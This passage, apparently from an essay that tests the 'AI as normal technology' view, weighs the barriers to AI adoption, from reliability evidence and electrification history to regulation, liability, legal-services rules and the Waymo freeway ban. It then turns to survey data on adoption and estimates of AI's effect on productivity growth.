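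High reliability takes a lot of use to establish. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, a company needs about 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure, and for less than once in a million tasks, it needs about three million. Ordinary benchmarks are far too small for this, and METR could not confidently estimate even the length of task at which agents succeed 95 percent of the time. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which nobody could establish by trial alone.

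The loop is much faster when mistakes do little harm. A bad ring design harms no one, so an agent can keep trying within a single day until a design passes its critic's review. Narayanan and Kapoor place booking travel and customer service nearer to driving than to chess, because errors in these tasks are serious enough to make learning from real use difficult. The index suggests that much paid digital work is nearer to chess in this respect, and I expect this first delay to last years rather than decades for such work.

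A product that works well for general use may still have to learn each customer's business. Much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this learning may therefore have to happen separately in each industry, or even each firm. Firms may also refuse to share the data that would let an AI company learn from all of them. An agent that handles insurance claims can read the policy documents before it starts, but it may have to make mistakes to learn which exceptions the managers always allow.

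## How organisations, regulation and liability slow adoption

Even after a company sells a dependable AI product, its customers have to reorganise their work around it, get permission to use it and settle who pays when it fails. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this takes a long time. Their main historical evidence is the electric motor, which American factories bought decades before it raised their productivity much.

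### How factories electrified

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. As Devine (1983) describes in *From Shafts to Wires*, the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

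Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and electricity probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. Factories usually replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In some textile mills, a single large motor drove more than a thousand looms. Later, manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Steam still supplied about 80 percent of the power for driving machinery around 1900.

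The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order they were used. One department could change its equipment while the others kept working. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929.

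Productivity rose with it. Total factor productivity (TFP), output per combined unit of labour and capital, had grown by less than 1 percent a year in American manufacturing for about three decades, but grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. At those rates, TFP rose by at least 63 percent in ten years, compared with at most 35 percent in the previous thirty.

The economic historian Paul David made electrification the standard example of slow diffusion. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay quotes his remark that electric dynamos, or generators, were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, lists what a general-purpose technology needs besides the invention, including new buildings, skills, forms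 of organisation, regulations and habits of mind. He thought these typically take decades to put in place, with some of the effort going into unsuccessful experiments.

Reorganisation took up only part of the 40 years. Before 1885 most motors produced less than one horsepower, and in the early 1890s steam was still cheaper for plants that needed a lot of power. Electricity prices fell substantially only after 1914. Owners also had reason to wait, because their old factories still worked and replacing them would have lost money. David and Wright attribute part of the productivity growth of the 1920s to the end of mass immigration from Europe, after which hourly wages rose 50 to 70 percent faster than prices and firms became choosier about whom they hired.

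The delay in electrifying factories included waiting for motors to improve, power to get cheaper and old buildings to wear out. A firm that adopts AI rarely has to wait for a building. Electrification is good evidence that a firm gains little from a new technology until it reorganises around it, but much weaker evidence of how many years that will take with AI.

### Reorganising an office

In an office, the equivalent of the line shaft is the route that work takes from one person to the next. Suppose an insurer buys an agent that assesses claims. The agent needs the customer's medical reports, but it doesn't have permission to read the system that stores them. It also has to learn the office's unwritten rules. When it finds a suspicious claim, it has to pass it to a fraud team that meets on Thursdays, so the customer still waits until Thursday even if the agent finishes its assessment a day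 earlier than a person would have.

The insurer could fix all of this, but the fraud team has a different manager with other priorities. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that they repeatedly find this pattern, in which AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation or other outside constraints make the steps that determine how long the job takes hard to speed up.

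AI companies have started to help organisations adopt AI. OpenAI sends engineers to work with customers such as the farm machinery maker John Deere, where they help farmers use AI for advice on applying pesticides. The engineers deal with data and handoffs directly, but each new customer requires skilled people.

A new firm has no old routines to rebuild. In the 1920s, investment in new plants gave manufacturers the chance to put a motor on every machine. Start-ups designed around AI might overtake older rivals in the same way, but only if the law lets them compete.

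### Getting permission

Some regulation is slow because regulators need evidence that takes time to gather. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that AI will need experiments on people or organisations to learn much of what is worth knowing, and that societies will not and should not let developers scale up those experiments quickly. For example, an AI system might design a cancer drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still have to wait five years to find out whether patients who take it survive that long.

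The Covid vaccines show how much of the remaining time can be cut. Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial in July 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. The companies overlapped steps that normally follow one another, and they enrolled more than 40,000 volunteers. But the trial was also fast because the virus was so widespread. Within a few months, 170 volunteers had fallen ill, which was enough to compare the vaccine and placebo groups. A trial for a disease that develops over a decade could not be that fast, however urgent the need.

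In the United States, software that diagnoses patients often counts as a medical device, and its maker usually has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before selling it. An AI developer may want to change its model several times a year, and if every change needed a new review, hospitals would be left using old versions. The agency now lets makers seek approval in advance for changes they plan to make, which removes some of the delay while still subjecting the changes to review.

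Professional licensing restricts who may do a job, however well someone else could do it, so improving an AI model does not by itself qualify it for a licence.

Narayanan and Kapoor use air traffic control as their example of stalled modernisation. Modernising it is mainly a problem of coordination. An airline gains little from new equipment until controllers can use it, controllers gain little until most aircraft carry it, and the system has to keep running during the change. In 2010 the Federal Aviation Administration ordered aircraft in busy airspace to broadcast their satellite-derived position. This was only one component of the system and the technology was already available, but the agency gave owners until 2020 to comply.

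Regulation can also speed up adoption, as Narayanan notes in his World Bank slides. For example, David and Wright attribute the cheap electricity of the 1920s partly to political changes that let utilities escape control by individual towns and build regional networks.

### Who pays for a mistake

An AI system can't pay damages or lose a licence, so when it makes a costly mistake, courts look for a person or company to hold responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fare refunds. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

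A firm that has to pay for mistakes may keep a person in charge even when the AI is usually right. Suppose letting an AI system settle insurance claims alone saves $50 a claim, but one claim in 10,000 leads to an error that costs $1 million. The expected loss is $100 a claim, so a human checker who catches most of these errors is worth paying for. If the error rate falls to one in 100,000, the expected loss is only $10 a claim, and the checker costs more than the firm saves by having one. But the firm would need to see about 300,000 claims in a row without such an error to be 95 percent confident that the rate is that low.

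Insurance could spread the cost of rare disasters, but insurers are wary. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A firm whose policy includes such a clause bears the whole loss itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor list malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation as overlapping safeguards in medicine. They expect doctors to use AI to transcribe notes or offer a second opinion, while remaining responsible for decisions.

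The insurance arithmetic also shows that the cost of liability depends on how often the AI system fails. Better design can therefore reduce that cost a great deal, once the firm has evidence that the system fails less often. This is a weakness in the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* that better design can't remove limits outside the system, since liability is a limit that courts impose from outside.

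### Why cheaper legal work may not make law cheaper

In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) apply the normal technology view to the legal profession. They distinguish what lawyers produce, such as contracts and motions, from what clients want, such as a settled dispute. AI can make lawyers' output much cheaper, but they give three reasons why the outcomes clients want might stay expensive.

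Licensing rules can slow adoption. American states forbid people without a licence to practise law, which can include applying the law to someone's particular circumstances. The non-profit Upsolve wanted to train volunteers to help people fill in New York's tick-box form for answering a debt-collection lawsuit. The options on the form include "laches", the defence that the other side waited too long to sue. A federal judge protected the volunteers from the licensing rules in 2022, but in September 2025 an appeals court ruled that the judge had applied the wrong test and removed the protection. It is unclear whether a chatbot could legally give the same help. LegalZoom, a company that automates routine legal documents, has faced lawsuits over unlicensed practice in several states since 2011.

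The second reason is that legal work is often a contest, in which each side needs to do better than the other. Gordon Tullock's model of contests, a standard one in economics, shows how this can absorb any saving. Suppose two sides dispute a sum V, each unit of legal work costs c, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total work. If the sides do a and b units, the first side expects to gain

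V × a / (a + b) − c × a.

Each side in a lawsuit keeps adding work until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. For one side, this happens when V × b / (a + b)² = c, where V is the amount in dispute, a and b are the units of work done by that side and its opponent, and c is the cost of a unit. The opponent reasons the same way, so both do V / (4c) units and each spends V / 4, whatever the price of legal work. In a dispute over $100,000, each side spends $25,000 whether a page of argument costs $500 or $50, and at the lower price the judge receives ten times as many pages.

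Something like this may have happened when documents became digital. In American lawsuits, the two sides must exchange relevant documents before trial, a stage called discovery. Software made documents easier to search, but there were far more of them, and lawyers could demand too many or bury the useful ones. An association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties produced more than 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial. Merger agreements also grew, from 35 pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016. Curl and colleagues admit that the evidence on discovery is too limited to show what digitisation caused, and longer contracts may simply be better.

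The arms-race model doesn't apply to legal work without an opponent, such as estate planning, or to people who buy no legal work at all. More than 70 percent of defendants in debt-collection cases lose because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit. For them, even one page of argument could change the result. The arms race is therefore a weak reason for pessimism about the people who most need cheap legal help, and licensing rules are a much stronger one.

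The third reason is that people still have to read what AI writes. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel predicts that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. Moving all American funding for civil legal aid, about $2.7 billion, to the federal courts would increase their capacity by at most 30 percent. Judges can use AI too, and an early report from Brazil suggests that it helps courts there close cases faster. But Curl and colleagues want human judges to keep deciding cases, which they acknowledge is a value judgement.

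Abramowicz (2026), in the Florida State University Law Review, is more hopeful. He argues that much legal procedure already depends, usually implicitly, on what lawyers cost. If courts made this explicit, they could respond to cheaper legal work by letting more cases go to a full trial. Clients might then get better justice for the same money, but only if courts changed their practice.

### Waymo and the freeways

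Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, already runs an unsupervised product in a dangerous setting, which most AI companies have yet to do. It gives more than half a million rides a week. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's own estimate that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

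Yet on 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three had driven into a construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another had apparently tried to get past a highway patrol vehicle holding back traffic. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) adds that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. The department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" and will lift the ban when Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

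The order covers only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

The crash figures and the ban are compatible. Construction closures are a tiny part of all driving, so a car can have an excellent average safety record and still endanger road workers by handling closures badly. Waymo's cars also share their software, so three of them in one closure suggest that the rest of the fleet might do the same. The police can't infer this about other human drivers when one ignores a barrier.

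The regulator acted within a week and did not restrict driving on city streets. The restriction slowed adoption, but it addressed a specific fault, and Waymo's engineers can end it by correcting that fault. People who want AI to spread quickly would have little reason to object to such a rule, since a serious accident involving road workers could have shut down Waymo's whole service.

### Schools

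In September 2026 the two largest American school districts announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students, Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*.

Unlike the freeway ban, these restrictions aren't a response to a particular fault, so engineers can't get them lifted by fixing one. A more capable model might strengthen the case for a ban, since it can do more of a pupil's homework. Whether the restrictions protect children depends on what pupils would have learned with AI, or failed to learn because of it, and a district can reasonably want to know that first.

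School bans can also end quickly. New York blocked ChatGPT on its school networks and devices in January 2023 and lifted the ban that May. The new restrictions are therefore weak evidence of what classrooms will look like in 2035. Their reach is also limited, because schools can't control what pupils do at home.

### Ways past the barriers

Those who expect a fast takeoff doubt that such barriers will last. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by the blogger dkalish, summarises a May 2025 debate between Kapoor and Eli Lifland of AI 2027. In the AI 2027 scenario, the United States and China create special economic zones without some of the usual obstacles, and profit and national rivalry drive firms to overcome other obstacles. Lifland conceded that Kapoor's slower future was plausible but thought it much less likely. dkalish partly agrees with Lifland, and expects businesses and governments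 to overcome some of the barriers as they bet on AI being important.

Governments have sometimes relaxed regulatory and liability barriers quickly. Within a year, the American government sped up the approval of Covid vaccines and shielded their makers from most lawsuits. Companies can also push governments to change the law. Curl and colleagues describe how Uber and Airbnb accepted fines, grew quickly and became so common that lawmakers had little choice but to legalise them.

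A special zone could greatly reduce licensing barriers, as could a government agreement to pay for accidents in the case of liability. The long-term effects of a drug would still take just as long to appear in patients. AI might help with some of the organisational barriers, for instance by observing how employees handle exceptions and writing the rules down. It would help less with air traffic control, where the hard part is getting many owners to pay for a change at the same time.

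The case for removing a barrier also depends on what the barrier does. The trial that waits for patients' results and the order that keeps cars out of construction zones both protect people, partly through the delay they cause. Waiting for an overworked official's signature protects nobody. Many rules protect people but also cause needless delay. Curl and colleagues object to the rules on practising law, though not to regulation in general, because those rules are vague and vary between states, which deters good services along with bad ones.

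In a Yale Law Journal Forum essay, the federal judge Stephanos Bibas argues for licensing less qualified legal helpers, much as medicine licenses nurse practitioners. He accepts that widespread cheap services would undermine many lawyers' business models. Lawyers therefore have a reason to defend their profession's rules whether or not those rules protect clients.

Arizona and Utah have loosened their rules on legal services. Arizona let people who are not lawyers own law firms, and Utah let companies apply for exemptions from its rules on ownership and on practising law. Utah's regulator received only 20 complaints in total. Curl and colleagues take this as a sign that the reforms did little harm, but they point out that clients often cannot judge legal work even after it is done, so those who got bad advice may not have known to complain.

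Lawyers and commerce groups asked the supreme courts of Arizona and Utah to limit the reforms. Arizona's court refused, and the number of authorised businesses there grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah's court raised its requirements, and the number fell from 39 to 11. Businesses in both states could buy the same AI models throughout.

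## How fast AI is being adopted

Survey estimates of the share of organisations using AI in 2026 range from a quarter to nearly nine tenths. The surveys differ mainly in what they count, and some of these measures support the normal technology view much more strongly than others.

### Why the surveys disagree

The lowest figure, 18 percent of firms at the end of 2025, comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks and asks whether they used AI in the previous two. The survey counts every firm equally, and about 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note). The Atlanta Fed surveyed executives in November 2025 and found 78 percent. It weighted each firm by its number of employees, so its figure is the share of the workforce whose employer uses AI. Allen treats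 this as an upper limit on how many people have access to AI tools at work.

Suppose a town has 99 shops with ten employees each and one hospital with 990, and only the hospital uses AI. Then 1 percent of employers have adopted AI, but half the town's workers work for an employer that has adopted it. If a fifth of the hospital's staff use it in a given week, a survey of workers will put adoption at 10 percent.

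Allen thinks differences of this kind are probably the biggest reason for the gap. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) study of the Census data, found that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. Weighting therefore explains only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Census Bureau and Atlanta Fed estimates. Much of the rest may come from who answers and how they understand the question. Allen suggests that firms may take the Census question to mean substantial use, while senior executives may feel pressure to report using AI.

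Managers can also be unaware that their employees use AI. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for tasks such as writing and searching for information in 23 percent of firms, while 18 percent of firms reported using it in a business function.

Payment records don't depend on survey answers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9 percent of businesses in data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, paid for an AI product in September 2026. But these records miss free tools and include subscriptions that nobody uses. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) says, based on payment data for that month, that more than half of all businesses paid for AI. That claim is too broad if Ramp's customers tend to adopt new software early. The figure of nearly nine tenths comes from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of 1,719 people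 in 97 countries, more than a third of whom work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

### Many users, few hours

Surveys of workers also measure how often people use AI. The polling company Gallup found that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work in the third quarter of 2026, according to *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026). That includes people who use it only a few times a year. Only 16 percent use it daily. Gallup's February survey of 23,717 employees had found that half used AI at work, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

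In a quarterly survey of adults aged 18 to 64, the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming also ask how much time people spend using generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* explains how they combine the days and minutes of use with the hours each person works to estimate the share of working hours spent using AI. The result is a range because people report their minutes in broad bands. Someone who works 40 hours a week and uses AI for 15 to 59 minutes a day on three of those days uses it for 2 to 7 percent of their working hours. For all workers in late 2024, the range was 1 to 5 percent.

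The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* has more recent results from the same survey, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the Census figures in order.

| Measure (United States) | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any business function | 17.3%, mid-November 2025 | 25.0%, 1 November 2026 | Kent Applied |
| Employees using AI at work at least a few times a year | 50%, February 2026 | 53%, third quarter of 2026 | Tom's Hardware; Kemp |
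| Employees using AI at work daily | 8%, mid-2025 | 16%, third quarter of 2026 | Allen; Kemp |
| Workers using generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2%, third quarter of 2024 | 39.2%, second quarter of 2026 | St. Louis Fed |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1%, third quarter of 2024 | 6.3%, second quarter of 2026 | St. Louis Fed |

Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, working hours assisted by AI grew by 54 percent and the number of weekly users by 39 percent. Dividing assisted hours by weekly users shows that the average weekly user had AI's help for about 16 percent of working hours, up from about 14.5 percent. These shares are approximate because some of the assisted hours belong to people who use AI less than weekly. Most of the growth in hours therefore came from new users, while existing users increased their use only a little. Gallup's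 figures suggest a larger increase in use per user, since daily use doubled in little over a year.

Use within firms is narrow as well. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, although 69 percent of their firms had adopted it. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that the share of workers using AI is at least a fifth in more than 80 percent of occupations, but reaches half for fewer than 3 percent of individual job tasks.

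Averages also hide a small group of heavy users. In a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 adults in the summer of 2026, 55 percent of workers did not use AI regularly. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 9 percent who said AI saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. The average of 6.3 percent of hours therefore describes almost no one's job well.

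### What the logistic curve predicts

The usual formula for the S-shaped spread that Rogers described, slow, then fast, then slow again, is the logistic curve,

share = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where K is the ceiling that adoption eventually approaches, r sets the speed, and t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half of K. The curve fits a process in which people learn from existing users. Growth is slow at the start because there are few users to learn from, and slow at the end because few non-users remain. Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology studies, describes adoption in much the same way in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), from his newsletter How to Think About Technology. Early adopters show what is possible, and others try the tool and keep it if it works for them.

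If K is 100 percent, the ratio of users to non-users grows by a constant factor each year. This ratio is 0.22 at 18 percent adoption and 0.33 at 25 percent. If that rise takes a year, the ratio grows by a factor of 1.52, so r = ln 1.52, or about 0.42. Half of firms use AI when the ratio reaches 1, three times its level in late 2026. That takes ln 3 / 0.42, or about 2.6 years, so adoption would reach 50 percent in mid-2029. It would reach 90 percent, where the ratio is 9, about 7.9 years after late 2026, in late 2034.

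In September 2023 the Census Bureau began asking firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services", and the share that did rose from 3.7 percent to about 10 percent by late 2025, as Tabarrok (2026) recounts in *AI and Employment*. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the wording to "any of its business functions", and measured adoption jumped to about 18 percent. Joining the two series would make adoption appear to have nearly doubled in a few weeks. The 18 and 25 percent figures both come from after the change.

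The Census Bureau changed its question again in October 2026, as Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes. Following an executive order, the Bureau now asks whether firms use "Super Intelligence or SI", notes that this was formerly called AI, and gives different examples. The last result under the old wording was 24.6 percent, and the next two were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many people.

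The 18 percent figure describes the winter of 2025–26, so the rise to 25 percent took somewhat less than a year. Based only on results from identically worded questions (17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 and 24.6 percent in early October 2026), the curve reaches half of firms around the end of 2028 and 90 percent in the spring of 2033.

Two measurements also aren't enough to determine the ceiling, K. If K is 60 percent, the original figures imply that adoption will reach half of firms in the second half of 2030 and will never reach 90 percent. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that adoption is already above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms, but a roofing company with three employees may never have much use for AI. Different data can also change the dates substantially. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, a 2025 analysis by the AI research group Epoch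 AI, fitted an S curve to Ramp's payment data and projected adoption by about 80 percent of businesses by 2028. The Census figures give about 40 percent for the middle of that year.

Firms' own plans are a useful check on the curve for the next six months. Lichtenberg reports that 28.2 percent of firms expect to be using AI by then, slightly below the curve's 29 percent. But firms have recently underestimated their adoption, which in late 2026 was 2.3 percentage points higher than they had predicted six months earlier. Short dips can also mislead. In September 2025, a chart by the investment firm Apollo appeared to show large companies starting to give up AI, but Willison's update of the chart shows use among firms with at least 250 employees rising from about 30 percent in February 2026 to about 41 percent in October.

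The curve doesn't measure how deeply firms use AI, which matters more for the normal technology view. A firm counts as an adopter once a manager drafts an advertisement with a chatbot, and it counts the same if it later rebuilds the whole department around AI. Applying the same formula to the share of working hours, with a ceiling of 100 percent, puts the halfway point around late 2036, more than seven years after the halfway point for firms. The ceiling for hours is surely lower, since a nurse spends much of a shift on tasks that generative AI can't assist, so the date only illustrates how far the depth of use lags behind the number of firms using AI.

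The calculation also assumes that r stays constant. Someone who expects a fast takeoff would reject that assumption, because AI that can learn a job on its own would be much easier to adopt than the AI that firms were buying in 2026.

### Doctors, lawyers and thinking models

Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, argued in 2025 that AI was already spreading faster than any earlier technology. He cited surveys in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year, and 62 percent of programmers used AI for coding. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on the most cautious organisations. A hospital has to buy, install and approve a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot without asking anyone.

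The three figures vary in reliability. The survey of doctors covered only those who already used language models, so it doesn't show how many doctors use them. The figure for lawyers came from Clio, a company that sells software to law firms. The American Bar Association's survey found a rise from 11 to 30 percent over the same period, which is still fast but means most lawyers were not using AI. The figure for programmers has held up best, and by 2025 about half of professional developers said they used AI tools every day.

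Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can learn little from even accurate figures of this kind without knowing what people use AI for. An American Medical Association survey found that a majority of doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11 percent the year before. This is strong evidence against the claim that doctors are handing over their judgement, though it describes the models of 2024. In the autumn of 2026, 27.6 percent of health care and social assistance businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI. Kent Applied found that nursing and residential homes used it at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. If Alexander is right that doctors are bypassing their institutions, the Census Bureau figure misses some of the use he has in mind.

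Narayanan and Kapoor also object to a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, far faster than other well-known services. Facebook and Instagram were of little use until a person's friends had joined, Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix charged a subscription. They add that after curious people had tried ChatGPT, it apparently took another year to grow from 100 million to 200 million users.

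They are right that the comparison is poor, but the slowdown did not last. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, ChatGPT had 110 million users in January 2024, 350 million that December and 500 million in April 2025. Growth was slow for a year after the first rush and then very fast, so neither the first two months nor the early slowdown was a good guide to later growth.

Narayanan and Kapoor's most striking figure is that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used thinking models on any given day. It comes from numbers that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave in August 2025, but the 1 percent applied to free users. Among Plus subscribers, the share was 7 percent. Since only about 5 percent of users paid, the overall share was at most about 1.3 percent, so Narayanan and Kapoor were roughly right.

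But within days of GPT-5's release, daily use of thinking models rose to 7 percent of free users and 24 percent of Plus subscribers. This happened because OpenAI stopped requiring people to choose a model from a menu, not because they had changed their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly count this as good product design, and it is also evidence that a developer can sometimes remove a barrier to adoption very quickly. Removing a menu is much easier than changing the organisational routines that hold back an insurer or a hospital.

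Alexander doubts that hours of use measure a technology's importance. He writes that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. This is a fair objection to using the 6.3 percent as a measure of influence, though hours are still useful for estimating productivity. He points out that AI 2027 depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military. If those three adopt AI quickly, the share of roofing companies that do so hardly matters to his argument, so the Census figures can't settle the dispute.

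### Comparisons with earlier technologies

Electricity took about four decades to reach 70 percent of American households, and the telephone took about six. Epoch AI found that adoption times have shrunk, from around 40 years for a technology introduced in 1900 to around 17 years for one introduced in 2000. If the trend is extended to 2022, when ChatGPT came out, a new technology would take about 8 years to reach 10 percent and 10.5 years to reach 30 percent. Epoch AI estimates that 10 percent of Americans used ChatGPT weekly within two years of its release, and 30 percent about six months later.

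However, wiring a house is a much bigger commitment than opening a website. ChatGPT spread over phones, computers and networks that people had already paid for, and Epoch AI thinks adoption times have been falling partly because infrastructure has improved. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly object to comparing generative AI with the personal computer, because computers were expensive and people may have used them for more hours. Bick and colleagues make a closer comparison by looking at use at work. They found that generative AI spread at work about as fast as the personal computer, measured from each technology's first mass-market product, but that overall it spread faster than either the computer or the internet.

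AI has reached individuals unusually fast and workplaces at a fairly ordinary pace. In his November 2026 newsletter post, Vinsel wrote that adoption patterns so far had been "totally normal, and boring even". He was writing mainly about how people come to use a tool, through information and learning, and most of the surveys fit that description. But people could hear about AI, try it and learn from their colleagues in the normal way, and adoption could still be complete in ten years.

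Rapidly falling prices are one reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen steeply within a few years, while factories waited more than three decades for cheap electricity.

Lower prices change little for someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day, because they can already use a free version. They matter more for agents that work for hours. The tests on freelance projects described earlier allowed up to $150 of computing per project. A tenfold fall in price would cut that to $15, though a firm would still have to pay someone to check the work. Buyers also may not take the saving. Epoch AI found that developers who paid for Anthropic's models moved almost entirely to the newest one within two months, which suggests that many would rather have better AI than cheaper AI.

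## What slow diffusion implies for economic growth

Most economists who have estimated AI's effect on productivity expect it to add less than one percentage point to annual growth over the next decade. They usually multiply the share of the economy's work that AI will change by the average saving on that work, and slow adoption keeps that share small.

### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's estimate

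The method comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose an economy spends $100 on producing its output, and $5 of that pays for tasks that AI makes 20 percent cheaper. The same output now costs $99, so the same labour and capital can produce about 1 percent more. This rise in TFP is roughly the affected share of spending (5 percent) times the saving (20 percent). The theorem holds for small changes in an economy where prices reflect costs.

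In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI and reached one of the lowest estimates. He expected AI to be profitable within ten years for tasks worth about 4.6 percent of GDP, and to cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4 percent. Since 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, TFP would be 0.66 percent higher after ten years, which adds about 0.07 percentage points to growth each year. GDP would rise by closer to 1 percent, according to MIT Sloan, because firms would also invest in new equipment. Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent may be too high, because the early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. When he allows for harder ones, his estimate falls below 0.53 percent.

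Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, break both of Acemoglu's figures into their components. Language models could do or greatly speed up tasks worth 19.9 percent of GDP, and companies would find this profitable for 23 percent of those tasks, which gives the 4.6 percent. AI would save 27 percent of the labour cost of each task, the average of a 14 percent gain in a study of customer service and a 40 percent gain in a writing experiment. Labour makes up 57 percent of the cost of these tasks, so the saving in total cost is 15.4 percent. Acemoglu's slightly lower 14.4 percent implies a labour share of about 53 percent. With the higher share, the ten-year gain is 0.70 percent instead of 0.66.

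That discrepancy is trivial compared with the uncertainty about the 23 percent figure, which comes from a study of computer vision. The study estimated how often American firms would save money by automating visual tasks at the prices of the time. Acemoglu's calculation therefore applies one year's computer vision prices to a decade of progress in a different kind of AI.

### Changing one input at a time

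Aghion and Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got a result almost ten times as large. Their exposure figure of 60 percent comes from a study of the abilities each job requires. They assumed that computing costs would fall by 22 percent a year, which would make AI profitable for about 50 percent of exposed tasks within ten years. They used 40 percent for labour savings because they included an experiment in which programmers gained 56 percent. The product, 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57, is 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 points a year.

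The gap comes from all three inputs together. Raising only the exposure to 60 percent increases the ten-year figure from 0.70 percent to 2.1 percent. Raising only the profitable share increases it to 1.5 percent, and raising only the labour saving increases it to 1.0 percent. These increases, of about three, two and one and a half times, multiply to nearly ten times.

Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure is the most doubtful of the three, because it counts tasks without weighting them by value. Their cost assumption now looks cautious, because the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen much faster than 22 percent a year. The formula gives 1.24 percentage points a year with every input at the top of its range, and 0.07, Acemoglu's estimate, with every input at the bottom.

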